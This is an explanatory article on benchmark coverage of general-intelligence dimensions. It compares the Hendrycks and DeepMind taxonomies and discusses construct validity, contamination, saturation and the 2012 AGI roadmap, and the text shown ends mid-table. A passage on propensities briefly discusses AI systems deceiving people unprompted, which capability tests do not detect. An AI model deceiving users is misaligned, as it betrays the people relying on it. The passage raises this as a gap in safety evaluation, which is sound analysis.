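# How Benchmarks Cover the Dimensions of General Intelligence: Mapping Tests, Finding Gaps and Measuring Progress Toward AGI

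## What it means for benchmarks to cover general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with roughly the breadth and level of human cognitive ability. Nobody can test a system on everything a human mind does, so researchers divide intelligence into a list of abilities, or *dimensions*, such as memory, reasoning and social understanding, and look for a test of each. Most of these tests are *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. *Coverage* is the extent to which a set of benchmarks validly measures every dimension on a given list. For example, ten excellent mathematics benchmarks on their own give poor coverage of a list that also includes social understanding.

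*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) splits a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a well-known test for language models, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is the number of answers that exactly match the correct one. Researchers can inspect the task and the metric directly, but they have to infer mathematical reasoning from them, and that inference can be wrong.

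Early benchmarks tested nearly the same tasks that people wanted computers to do, so their scores needed little inference. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) traces the practice to the 1960s, when buyers wanted to compare computers on standard jobs. From the mid-1980s, Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA, the US military's research agency, promoted a similar arrangement for speech recognition and machine translation, in which competing teams shared training data and a referee scored their entries. A program that did well in the speech contest was useful because transcribing speech was the goal. Benchmarks for general intelligence require more inference because the tasks they test are not the goal itself.

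### Where the term AGI came from

The first known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in a 1997 paper on arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. He used it for systems that equal or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can stand in for people in nearly any industrial or military operation. They did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain, as long as they could do the work.

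The term spread by another route. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, was editing a book on ambitious AI projects with Cassio Pennachin, under the working title "Real AI". In a MIRI interview, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), he recalled thinking that title too provocative because narrow AI is also real. He emailed friends for ideas, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?* (2011), Goertzel dated this to "2002 or so" and wrote that he heard of Gubrud's paper only some years later. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-authored, gives the date as 2001. The book's definition differs from Gubrud's. It requires some self-understanding and self-control, success on varied problems in varied contexts, and the ability to learn to solve problems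 that were unknown to the system when it was built.

The term "artificial general intelligence" was also a criticism of other AI research. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes it as a reaction to projects like Deep Blue, the chess machine that beat Garry Kasparov. Some researchers felt that their colleagues had given up on broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers the term as a put-down of everyone else's work, some of which later helped the field advance.

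Neither definition came with a test, and people have since come to use the term differently. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser observes that people now conflate generality with superhuman performance, though the two vary independently. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. The AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that when the head of Nvidia and the president of OpenAI said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, neither gave a definition or a threshold.

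### Why one high score is weak evidence of generality

People who do well on one kind of cognitive question tend to do well on others, and many psychologists attribute this to a common "g factor" of general intelligence. Goertzel liked that the term "AGI" echoes the g factor, though he conceded that no real system will ever be totally general. Other researchers dispute that a common factor explains the pattern. The psychologist Alison Gopnik denies that general intelligence exists, and points out that abilities can trade off against each other. For example, young children learn fast but plan badly.

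Even the statistical regularity may not hold for machines. Chess is the standard example. Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1979 that winning at chess would take general intelligence, but the programs that won did it by searching a tree of moves and countermoves, which doesn't help with problems that can't be represented as such a tree. Mitchell makes the same point about the bar exam and other human tests, where a machine with a lawyer's score may be unable to do what a person with that score can do.

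Roitblat (2025) argues in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* that inferring general intelligence from correct answers is a logical fallacy, because other things could also produce them. His example is Winogrande, a common-sense benchmark in which a system must decide what an ambiguous word refers to. In one sentence of this type, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. A reader works out who was afraid, but a program could get the same answer merely by having learned that "feared" appears more often with "councilmen" than with "demonstrators".

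Raji and colleagues object to how tasks are chosen for benchmarks presented as general. They compare these benchmarks to a Sesame Street storybook museum that is supposed to contain everything in the whole wide world. It has a Carrot Room and a Tall Hall, and its last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside. ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures, and GLUE, a set of English-language tasks, became markers of general vision and general language understanding, although convenience had shaped what such collections included. They argue that a real test of general ability would need tasks chosen systematically or from a theory of the abilities concerned.

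A serious counterargument comes from Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who told Musser that language may be an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains an open-ended range of other abilities. If he is right, testing one well-chosen domain could stand in for testing many. But this is an empirical claim about how abilities are related in language models, and checking it requires measuring the other abilities.

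A list of dimensions with a test for each directly answers the criticism that benchmarks are too narrow. It does much less to answer Roitblat's objection that no set of benchmarks can demonstrate generality, because each has known answers and none reveals how a system succeeded. In their framework, Burnell and colleagues set aside the question of method and consider only what a system accomplishes.

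### When a test exists and the gap remains

A *coverage gap* is a dimension that no adequate benchmark measures. A dimension can have a famous benchmark and still be a gap if that benchmark is inadequate. Burnell and colleagues identify metacognition as a gap, meaning a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking.

The most common reason is weak *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair jobs from real open-source software, was for a time the standard measure of AI programming skill. One job requires a change to a tool called Pylint, and the automatic check fails any solution that lacks a function named `get_annotation`. The job description never mentions that name, so a correct repair that uses a different one fails, and the check partly measures whether a model happens to guess the name. OpenAI,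 which had curated the set, examined 138 problems that one of its models did not solve consistently and found material faults in 59.4% of them (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

Few benchmark makers check carefully for such faults. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmark papers and found that 53.4% offered some evidence of construct validity, though this figure is approximate because reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately. One statistical check is to compare how models score on different benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example of mathematics. If several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should rise and fall together across models (convergent validity). They should also correlate less closely with scores on tests of other abilities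 (discriminant validity). If mathematics scores track reading scores as closely as they track each other, they don't measure a separate ability.

*Contamination* is the presence of test questions, or close copies, in a model's training data. When OpenAI gave Gemini 3 Flash only the ID of one SWE-bench Verified problem, the model reproduced details of the problem text and the official fix word for word. All the leading models OpenAI tested could do something similar for at least some problems. OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro. In July 2026, after pass rates on its public part had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the public tasks were also broken, and withdrew the recommendation.

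The usual defence against contamination is a *held-out test*, whose questions stay private so that systems cannot train on them. For example, developers might submit their system to an examiner, who runs the test on their own computer and returns a score. But if the scoring rejects correct answers, keeping the test private doesn't fix the error and makes it harder for outsiders to notice.

Benchmarks can also reach *saturation*, the point at which leading systems score so high that the test no longer separates them. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across academic subjects, is a clear example. Several leading models score above 90% on it, and reports on GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 omit it, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026). In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated only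 if the top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems attainable. If the top models have similar but low scores, the benchmark has only stagnated, and a new kind of model may widen the gaps between scores again. A benchmark is not necessarily saturated when models reach human level, because they can pass that level and still differ from one another.

By this measure, 29 of the 60 language benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues studied showed saturation. Keeping test sets private made little difference, but only four of the 60 were private, so the evidence is thin. The finding is still plausible, because systems can get better at answering questions even when those questions are hidden. If a saturated benchmark was valid, its saturation is a sign of progress in the ability it measures, even though it can no longer rank the best systems.

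If every dimension has a sound test, the results for each dimension together form a *cognitive profile*. Burnell and colleagues express each result as the percentage of people the system outperforms. A *jagged profile* combines very high results with very low ones. For example, a system might outperform 99% of people at general knowledge but only 9% at learning an unfamiliar card game. Its average of 54% would suggest that it is slightly better than an ordinary person, which is not accurate for either ability.

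### A toy coverage matrix

Researchers use a *coverage matrix* to record which dimensions each task tests, with tasks as rows and dimensions as columns. Here is an invented example with four tasks and five dimensions.

| Task | Knowledge | Reasoning | Visual perception | Social understanding | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz on history and biology | ✓ | | | | |
| Logic puzzles in words | | ✓ | | | |
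| Logic puzzles in pictures | | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| Explaining why a character in a story lied | | | | ✓ | |

Reasoning has two ticks. A system that does well on the worded puzzles but badly on the pictured ones probably reasons adequately and has a problem elsewhere. The second row makes that diagnosis possible.

Visual perception has a tick only in a row that also requires reasoning, so its score has to be inferred. Suppose the system solves 95% of the worded puzzles and 40% of the pictured ones. If both sets need equally hard reasoning, a misread picture always leads to a wrong answer, and reading and reasoning errors are independent, then the system reads about 42% of the pictures correctly (0.40 divided by 0.95). Without the worded puzzles, the 40% score would fit any reading accuracy from 40% to 100%, because we couldn't tell whether the system had misread the pictures or reasoned badly.

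None of the four tasks tests learning, so two systems could get identical scores on all four even if one picks up new skills in minutes and the other never does.

The ticks are judgements about which abilities a test requires. Working out why a character lied, for example, surely takes some reasoning. If that test is also ticked for reasoning, then social understanding also has no test that covers it alone.

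### The steps of a coverage exercise

Published proposals differ in detail and often skip a step, but the full procedure runs like this:

1. Choose the dimensions. In the toy case, five column headings.
2. Map existing tasks onto them, by expert judgement or from patterns in the scores.
3. Find the gaps: learning, which is empty, and arguably visual perception, which never appears alone.
4. Build tests for them. For learning, one might teach an invented card game and score play after each round.
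5. Score systems and people on the same tasks. Burnell and colleagues want a human baseline from a representative sample of adults with at least upper secondary education, who work under the same instructions and with the same tools as the system.
6. Revise, as systems solve some tests and as experience shows that some columns were badly drawn.

Every step after the first depends on which list of dimensions is used. The five headings above weren't drawn from any particular source. Adding motor control would give the matrix another empty column, while merging learning into memory could make an existing memory test appear to close the gap even though no one had tested learning. Some proposals take their headings from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model of human intelligence, and DeepMind's come from a wider reading of cognitive science, so a set of benchmarks can cover every dimension on one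 list and miss many on another.

An empty column means that an ability is unmeasured, so it gives no evidence about whether systems have that ability. The column may be empty because nobody has built a test yet, because the ability is hard to isolate, or because it matters to human minds but not to machines. Burnell and colleagues hypothesise that a system with a serious weakness in any of their ten faculties will probably fail at some real-world tasks that most people manage. They also write that empirical work still has to demonstrate the link between each faculty and real-world performance. Until someone does that work, the practical importance of an unmeasured ability is partly a guess.

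## Where the lists of dimensions come from

The two most detailed lists of dimensions in current use each have ten entries, and both are based on research about people. One adapts *CHC theory*, the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human intelligence, which psychologists built from patterns in test scores. The other comes from Google DeepMind, whose researchers drew on experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients. The two lists divide the mind differently, so the same task can count towards different dimensions depending on the list used.

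### From test scores to a hierarchy of abilities

*Factor analysis* is a statistical method that explains correlations among many test scores by a few underlying variables, called factors. Suppose 1,000 people take a vocabulary test, a general-information test and a test of mentally rotating blocks. If people who do well at vocabulary also tend to do well at general information, while block rotation follows a different pattern, an analyst may conclude that the first two tests share a factor. A test's *loading* is the strength of its link to a factor. If vocabulary has a loading of 0.8 and general information has one of 0.6, and the tests share only this factor, their scores should correlate at 0.48 (0.8 times 0.6). In practice, the analyst starts with the correlations and estimates the loadings from them.

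Factors can correlate with each other too, so the analyst can repeat the procedure on them. This is how CHC theory gets its three levels. The lowest level contains narrow abilities, such as induction or scanning a map for a route. Related narrow abilities form broad abilities, such as visual processing. Above these there may be one general ability, the g factor.

Charles Spearman proposed the g factor in 1904. His student Raymond Cattell preferred several general capacities, including fluid reasoning, which people use on unfamiliar problems, and crystallised intelligence, which they build up by learning. John Horn extended Cattell's scheme. In 1993, John Carroll published a reanalysis of more than 460 sets of test data. Horn compared it to Mendeleev's periodic table. Carroll's scheme had eight broad abilities and over 70 narrow ones, according to the review *Giftedness*. A later version of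 Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory has 16 broad abilities.

Cattell, Horn and Carroll never agreed on a joint theory. In *Carroll’s Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, McGrew (2023) recalls that the test designer Richard Woodcock negotiated the name "Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory" with Horn and Carroll in 1999, because two teams writing intelligence tests for the same publisher needed a name for the model they were using. Carroll thought that g might reflect something biological, while Horn thought it was a statistical abstraction. Both came to dislike the name because it implied that they agreed, and McGrew now recommends speaking of "CHC theories". The disagreement matters for measuring AGI because, if Horn was right, a total score across broad abilities is a convenient summary that doesn't measure any single ability, even in people.

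The number of broad abilities also depends on the statistical model. In 2003 McGrew and Carroll analysed the scores of 1,618 Americans aged 14 to 19 on 46 tests. McGrew finished the work in 2022 and found a general factor and ten broad ones. Two of the ten were speed factors, one for simple perceptual tasks and one for timed reading, writing and arithmetic. When he fitted two other models to the same scores, separating the speed factors no longer made sense, so he merged them. The general factor explained between 6% and 74% of the variation in a test's scores, depending on the test (the squares of its loadings, which ranged from 0.25 to 0.86).

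Carroll trusted factor analysis more when it separated two abilities than when it grouped them together. He reasoned that the processes behind two tests are probably different if their scores don't correlate, but may be different even if they do. This caution matters when researchers apply the same categories to machines.

### Ten dimensions for a well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose cognitive abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Hendrycks and his co-authors, who include McGrew, chose CHC theory because they consider it the best-supported model of human cognition and because psychologists have spent decades designing tests to isolate its abilities. Each of their ten dimensions counts for 10% of an AGI Score, on which GPT-5 got 57%.

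The list doesn't copy the broad abilities of CHC theory one for one. It combines general knowledge with specialist knowledge, and processing speed with reaction speed, which CHC theory separates. It keeps memory storage separate from memory retrieval, following a recent revision of the theory.

Each dimension contains narrow abilities with their own weights. For example, Long-Term Memory Storage consists of associative memory (4%), memory for meaning (3%) and verbatim memory (3%). In one associative task, the tester introduces several fictional people with their ages, jobs and hobbies. After the system has had 48 hours' worth of other experiences, the tester opens a new session and asks which person is the botanist. In the original session, the system could reread the conversation, which would test working memory instead.

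Hendrycks and colleagues name a counterpart in CHC theory for most of the narrow abilities. They name none for theory of mind (working out what other people believe or want), planning, adapting to changed rules, avoiding invented facts, or having a natural-sounding voice. These five abilities make up 11% of the total. They were presumably added because they matter for current AI systems, so the list is based on a judgement about AI as well as findings about people.

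### Ten faculties from cognitive science

Burnell and colleagues call their dimensions *faculties*. Some of their evidence comes from patients who have lost one ability but kept another. People with amnesia, for example, have trouble learning new facts but can still learn a new skill through practice, which suggests that learning skills and learning facts are separate abilities. Factor analysis would reveal the same split only if the two abilities varied separately among the people who took the tests.

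Eight of the faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Executive functions are the abilities that keep behaviour directed at a goal, such as planning and suppressing habits. The other two faculties, problem solving and social cognition, are composites of several basic ones. Solving a practical problem, for instance, requires understanding it, recalling relevant facts, dividing it into steps and carrying them out.

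Burnell and colleagues judge a system only by what it achieves. Psychologists usually divide human memory into short-term and long-term stores, but these may be specific to brains, so Burnell and colleagues define memory only by how much information a system keeps, for how long and how accurately. A model that stores facts in its weights and one that looks them up in a built-in database could both do well.

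They don't apply this rule consistently. Under reasoning, they write that automatic pattern matching would typically not count. That is a condition on how the system gets its answer, which a tester can't check from correct answers alone. They also include the generation of internal thoughts but concede that these may be difficult or impossible to evaluate, so a coverage matrix could have a column for thought generation that no task can test.

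Several boundaries between the faculties are also loose. The paper notes that selective attention often counts as an executive function, and that a system's knowledge of its own abilities could be a special case of world knowledge. It separates learning from memory by the type of failure. A system that can recall old facts but can't update them has a learning failure, while one that learns a new fact and later loses it has a memory failure.

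### The two lists side by side

The crosswalk below matches the lists by ability, using the detailed definitions in both papers. The percentages are shares of the AGI Score. Some matches are approximate because the two groups divide abilities differently. Burnell and colleagues cite the earlier list among efforts that don't cover the full breadth of human cognition, but they don't map their faculties onto that list.

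| Ability | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | General Knowledge, 10% | Memory (semantic memory) |
| Reading and writing | Reading and Writing, 10% | Perception and generation |
| Mathematics | Mathematical Ability, 10% | Reasoning and problem solving |
| Deduction and induction | On-the-Spot Reasoning, 6% | Reasoning; also fluid reasoning, under problem solving |
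| Planning | On-the-Spot Reasoning, 1% | Executive functions |
| Theory of mind | On-the-Spot Reasoning, 2% | Social cognition |
| Adapting to changed rules | On-the-Spot Reasoning, 1% | Mainly executive functions |
| Working memory | Working Memory, 10% | Executive functions |
| Retaining new information | Long-Term Memory Storage, 10% | Learning and memory |
| Producing many ideas quickly | Long-Term Memory Retrieval, up to 6% | Executive functions (cognitive flexibility) |
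| Avoiding invented facts | Long-Term Memory Retrieval, 4% | No single entry; nearest are semantic memory and metacognition |
| Understanding images and video | Visual Processing, 7% | Perception; spatial tasks under problem solving |
| Generating images and video | Visual Processing, 3% | No entry |
| Hearing and speech | Auditory Processing, 10% | Perception and generation |
| Speed | Speed, 10% | No faculty; a separate measurement on every task |
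| Attention | No dimension; part of reasoning and working memory | Attention |
| Metacognition | No dimension | Metacognition |
| Motor control | Excluded, apart from moving a pointer (1%, under Speed) | Generation |
| Cooperation, negotiation, persuasion | No entry | Social cognition |

Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind and manipulate it, as when someone does a sum in their head. Hendrycks and colleagues make it its own dimension, with separate tests for text, sound, images and combinations. Burnell and colleagues list it as one of six executive functions because, they say, it coordinates memory, attention and sometimes reasoning. They don't say how to weight the six or propose an overall score. But if someone averaged the six, and then averaged the ten faculties, working memory would account for about 1.7% of the result, compared with 10% of the AGI Score.

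Theory of mind, by contrast, makes up 2% of the AGI Score but would make up about 3.3% of a DeepMind total with the same equal averaging. DeepMind lists it as one of three parts of social cognition, along with reading social cues and social skills such as negotiation. Hendrycks and colleagues require human-level accuracy on two theory of mind benchmarks. In a typical question, a tin of crisps contains mould, Mary picks it up in a shop and walks to the till, and the system has to say whether she is likely to know about the mould. Hendrycks and colleagues also test some social understanding under other dimensions, counting empathy as common sense and reading facial expressions as vision. Because social abilities are spread out in this way, a system could be bad at all of them without scoring especially low on any one dimension.

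Speed is a dimension in CHC theory because people differ in it consistently. Hendrycks and colleagues test ten kinds of speed, from reading to reaction time, and award 1% for each one where the system is at least as fast as an average well-educated adult. Time spent "thinking" counts against the system. Burnell and colleagues object that speed depends partly on hardware and network connections, so they want testers to record it for every task but not treat it as a faculty. This is a good objection for machines, because the same model could gain several points of AGI Score by moving to faster chips, without learning anything. Burnell and colleagues still agree that speed matters in use, since a self-driving car has to recognise a hazard in time to avoid it.

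DeepMind's list includes attention and metacognition as separate faculties, but the list by Hendrycks and colleagues has no dimension for either. Hendrycks and colleagues define on-the-spot reasoning as the flexible control of attention, so they test attention mainly through tasks that also require other abilities. They partly test metacognition by checking whether a system notices that a document doesn't answer a question, or avoids inventing a fact. They don't test how accurately it can estimate its own chance of being right, which Burnell and colleagues list as a separate ability. A set of benchmarks could therefore cover every dimension behind the AGI Score and still leave a gap in metacognition on DeepMind's list.

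Burnell and colleagues leave image generation out of their taxonomy, and mention it as an ability that AI systems have and humans lack. Hendrycks and colleagues include it. They accept that people can imagine only simple pictures directly and need tools to produce complicated ones, but they regard turning an abstract idea into a new image as a critical part of general intelligence today.

### One card-sorting task in both lists

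The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test is a psychological test in which a person sorts cards whose symbols vary in colour, shape and number. The examiner does not explain the sorting rule and says only whether each choice is right or wrong. Once the person has worked out the rule, for example sorting by colour, the examiner changes it without warning, perhaps to shape.

Hendrycks and colleagues use this test to measure adaptation, a narrow ability they place under on-the-spot reasoning. A system earns the full 1% if it makes fewer than 15 total errors, provided further checks rule out memorisation and show the result is robust.

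Burnell and colleagues don't mention the test, but their definitions suggest that it would fall under at least three faculties. Finding the first rule takes inductive reasoning, which is part of the reasoning faculty. Using the examiner's feedback to improve is reinforcement learning, which is part of the learning faculty. After the rule changes, the person has to suppress a habit that used to work (inhibitory control) and switch to another way of sorting (cognitive flexibility), which are both executive functions.

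Suppose two systems each make 20 errors. The first makes 18 before it finds the initial rule, and then adapts to every change almost immediately. The second finds each rule quickly but keeps using the old one long after it has stopped working. Neither meets the 15-error threshold, so they look the same on the AGI Score, but the first is poor at induction and the second at inhibition. Burnell and colleagues want tasks that isolate particular abilities so that testers can diagnose weaknesses like these. A tester could get closer to that with the same cards by changing the scoring to follow the finer list, counting errors before the first rule separately from errors after each change.

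### What the lists leave out

Hendrycks and colleagues exclude motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors or limbs. They don't assume that an AGI must have a body, and they let it use a virtual mouse for the one movement task they include. This distinction between mind and equipment is hard to apply consistently, though, because they award 3% of the score for a natural, responsive voice, which is arguably as much output equipment as a hand is.

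Burnell and colleagues include control of a body or robot in their list, but they leave touch, smell and the sense of temperature for later versions because it is unclear how much these contribute to intelligent behaviour. They acknowledge that all three could help a system that cooks or works in a factory. Benchmarks that covered their whole list might therefore not test whether a robot can tell by feel that it is crushing an egg.

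Neither list has a dimension for creativity. Burnell and colleagues explain that a creative product is usually expected to be both new and good, but that people disagree about what is good, especially when the product is unlike anything before it. They prefer to test abilities that contribute to creativity, such as knowledge and the ability to generate varied ideas. Hendrycks and colleagues include idea-generation tasks under memory retrieval, such as listing as many uses of a pencil as possible in a minute. Producing many ideas in these tasks wouldn't show that a system could write a good novel.

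The most consequential omission for safety is *propensities*, meaning what a system tends to do as opposed to what it can do. Burnell and colleagues count deception as a social skill, while noting that it could be harmful, so a system that deceives people well when asked would do better on social cognition. A tendency to deceive people without being asked would be a propensity. Burnell and colleagues consider propensities critical for decisions about deployment but outside the scope of their paper, and the AGI Score also measures only capabilities. A perfect profile on either list would therefore not show whether the system was safe to use.

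Some lists omit dimensions because of what the lists are for. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments on economic policy, published its AI Capability Indicators in 2025 to help policymakers compare AI with human abilities. Development took five years, with 32 experts writing the technical chapters and 25 others reviewing them. *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators* (Párraga Pérez, 2025) lists nine domains. Manipulation (handling objects) and robotic intelligence are physical. The other seven are vision; language; social interaction; problem solving; creativity; metacognition and critical thinking; and knowledge, learning and memory.

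Each domain has a scale of five levels, with the abilities hardest for AI towards the top, and a short description of what a system at each level can do reliably. The OECD describes this version as a beta. Its list is coarser than the other two in places. For example, it puts knowledge and learning in one domain, so a system that knows a great deal but can't retain anything new would be hard to place. But it includes creativity and two domains of physical skill. Governments that want to know about jobs need the physical domains to assess work such as plumbing. A later OECD paper compared AI's levels in the nine domains with the requirements of different occupations to estimate how exposed each occupation is to AI.

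### Whether human categories fit machines

All three lists start from human abilities, and a machine may not be organised like a human. Some critics doubt that CHC theory correctly describes even people. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two critical discussions from 2019, one by John Wasserman and one by Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom. Critics have complained that the theory explains little and doesn't make testable predictions. They have also called it circular, because designers used the theory to build the Woodcock-Johnson intelligence tests and researchers then used scores from those tests to confirm it.

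McGrew, a co-author of those tests, accepts that this was a fair criticism of the early research but considers it moot now. He cites a study of more than 3,900 people across six test batteries, which supported the theory's classification of 65 out of 66 tests. This is better evidence than scores from one battery, but it is not fully independent of the theory. Hendrycks and colleagues report that almost all major individually administered intelligence tests have moved towards designs based on CHC theory since the late 1990s. If designers build a test to measure a particular broad ability and the scores fit that ability, this shows that they built the test well, but it is weaker evidence that the mind is divided that way.

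The theory also rests on data from people who don't represent all of humanity. According to *Towards a Model of Valued Human Cognitive Abilities*, Carroll's data came from studies published between 1925 and 1987, mostly in Europe and North America, and South Africa was the only African country represented. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their examples, which are in English and often assume American culture.

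A more basic difficulty is that factor analysis describes how people differ from one another. It can't find an ability that everyone in a sample has to the same degree, because such an ability produces no correlations. Yet a machine could lack an ability that all healthy adults share. Correlations between human abilities may also not hold for machines. For this reason, Hendrycks and colleagues give fluid reasoning the same weight as every other dimension, although it strongly predicts how people do on other tests. Equal weights make sense when we don't know which abilities matter most, but they don't help if the boundaries between the abilities are wrong.

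A category can change meaning when it is applied to machines instead of people. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues ask how many times "r" occurs in "raspberry", and classify this task under the CHC ability to decode written words. A person who couldn't do it might have trouble reading. But a language model receives text in chunks called tokens, which are often longer than a letter, so it can fail at counting letters and still understand a long document. Burnell and colleagues deal with this by adding text perception as a separate kind of perception, although humans have no direct equivalent. They propose that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it on a page.

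Text perception is the only clearly non-human ability that the paper adds to its taxonomy. The paper also mentions LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light, and predicts that future systems will develop abilities that don't fit the taxonomy. It says that some aspects of human cognition probably don't matter for machines. It presents the taxonomy as a practical starting point for evaluation and says that later versions will have to find and incorporate new abilities. This is reasonable, but the paper doesn't yet explain how anyone would notice an ability that no human test measures.

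Hendrycks and colleagues give a more positive defence. They argue that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence, and that human categories can reveal weaknesses that workarounds hide. For example, models can't store new memories permanently, so developers often give them a very long context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). Developers also connect models to search engines because the models' recall is unreliable. Testing long-term storage in a new session would reveal the memory problem, which a test of finished work might miss. Hendrycks and colleagues predict that such workarounds will fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. If engineers find a workaround that succeeds on those tasks, the missing human ability will matter much less in practice.

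How serious the objection is depends on what a researcher wants to know. Human dimensions are appropriate almost by definition for judging whether a system matches the breadth of human ability, and a system that can't form lasting memories falls short however it is built. But to explain why a system fails, or predict what it will fail at next, researchers need dimensions that correspond to something in the machine. Human test scores can't establish this correspondence, although researchers can look for it by running factor analysis on the scores of many AI models.

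## Mapping whole tasks onto abilities by expert judgement

Factor analysis needs scores from many systems, and in the 2000s hardly any AI system could attempt a broad set of tests, so researchers who wanted a coverage matrix had to fill it by judgement. For each task, such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, they decided which abilities it would require. This method works before any system has taken the test, but it relies on the experts' guesses about how a machine would have to do the task.

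### The 2012 roadmap

In October 2009 a group of AI researchers met at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville to plan a roadmap to AGI. Adams, Arel and colleagues published the result in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (2012). They thought the greatest non-technical obstacle to progress was that research groups had no common framework for comparing their results. They took the roadmap's goal from Nils Nilsson, an early leader of the field, who wrote in 2005 that human-level AI would make it possible to automate most of the tasks people do for pay.

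Their map has two axes, both from developmental psychology. One follows Jean Piaget's stages of individual development, from infants learning to grasp and crawl to adolescents reasoning about hypothetical events. The other follows Lev Vygotsky's account of how children learn from their surroundings, by turning speech into silent thought, doing things with help that they couldn't do alone, and learning to use cultural tools such as books and calculators.

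Adams and colleagues also listed 14 dimensions, which they called competency areas: perception, actuation (moving and using tools), memory, attention, reasoning, planning, learning, communication, social interaction, motivation, emotion, modelling oneself and others, building and creation, and quantitative skills. Each has a few subareas, such as working memory and memory for events under memory. They described the list as intuitive and said cognitive science couldn't yet supply a complete one. They still wanted a list because researchers without one tend to choose only tasks that suit their own test environment.

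They deliberately left the 14 areas unordered because any fixed order would have favoured one group of researchers. Some wanted to start with perception and movement and add language later, while those who worked with formal logic usually wanted the reverse.

The tasks came in *scenarios*, each combining a set of tasks with an environment. The article refers to seven scenarios but describes only six under their own headings. The seventh may be Nilsson's goal, which also appears on the map.

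- In general video-game learning, a system plays games that its developers have never seen. It gets only the picture, the sound and a controller, and learns from its score.
- In preschool learning, a robot or virtual character plays with blocks and balls and talks with people, while testers give it adapted versions of psychologists' tasks for young children.
- In reading comprehension, a system works through the grade-school reading curriculum, starting with picture books, and takes the same assessments as the children.
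- In story and scene comprehension, a system watches a film or cartoon and describes it in words, or turns a written story into another form.
- In school learning, a virtual student joins a real high-school class on a big screen. Testers might also measure whether its presence helps or hinders the human students.
- In the coffee test, a robot makes coffee in a house it has never entered.

Adams and colleagues placed the scenarios on the map by how much cognitive development each requires. Video games and story comprehension cover large areas of it because both range from very simple to very hard. For example, Pong requires little more than tracking a ball, while later games require three-dimensional vision and long-term strategy.

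They then looked for "whitespace", regions that no scenario covered well. They named artistic appreciation and performance, structured social interaction such as negotiation and leadership, and complex activities such as rescue work or shopping in a physical shop. They invited other researchers to propose scenarios for these regions. The next step would be to write specific tasks, each with its own measure of success, until the tasks for a scenario covered all 14 areas. They suggested a few dozen related tasks in an environment that the developers couldn't know in advance, such as any preschool rather than a particular one.

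They looked for whitespace among the scenarios on the map rather than for empty columns in a coverage matrix. The ten example tasks in their article's small matrix cover only seven of the 14 areas, with none for perception, attention, planning, motivation, emotion, building or quantitative skills. The examples were only illustrations, but they show that a scenario can fill a region of the map before anyone has written a task for most of the abilities involved.

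Adams and colleagues also proposed a rough measure of progress. If a system did well on tasks covering 25% of the competency areas in several scenarios, its makers could claim interesting progress. At 50% they could claim very substantial progress, and at 90% they could say they were close to AGI. Adams and colleagues admitted that this measure wasn't rigorous. One problem is that it counts every area equally, so a system could reach 50% without being able to learn or remember anything.

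### One row by hand: the coffee test

The idea for the coffee test came from Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple. According to MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013), he predicted in PC World in July 2007 that nobody would ever build a robot that could make coffee in an unfamiliar home. Under the rules that Adams and colleagues supplied, the robot starts at the front door of a home whose owner has agreed to the test but has no connection with the developers. It has to knock or ring, explain why it is there, find the kitchen and the equipment, make the coffee as the householder likes it, and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically. Adams and colleagues thought a ten-year-old could do this in the vast majority of homes after a week of practice.

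The table below fills in the row for this test. The first four entries come from the example tasks in the article and the next three from its description of the test. The last three are inferences from the rules.

| Competency area | Why the coffee test needs it |
|---|---|
| Communication | Understanding a gesture towards the kitchen |
| Actuation | Moving around without hitting people, furniture or pets |
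| Social interaction | Reacting properly after knocking on the wrong door |
| Reasoning | Working out that a drip pot can be used without its top but a percolator can't |
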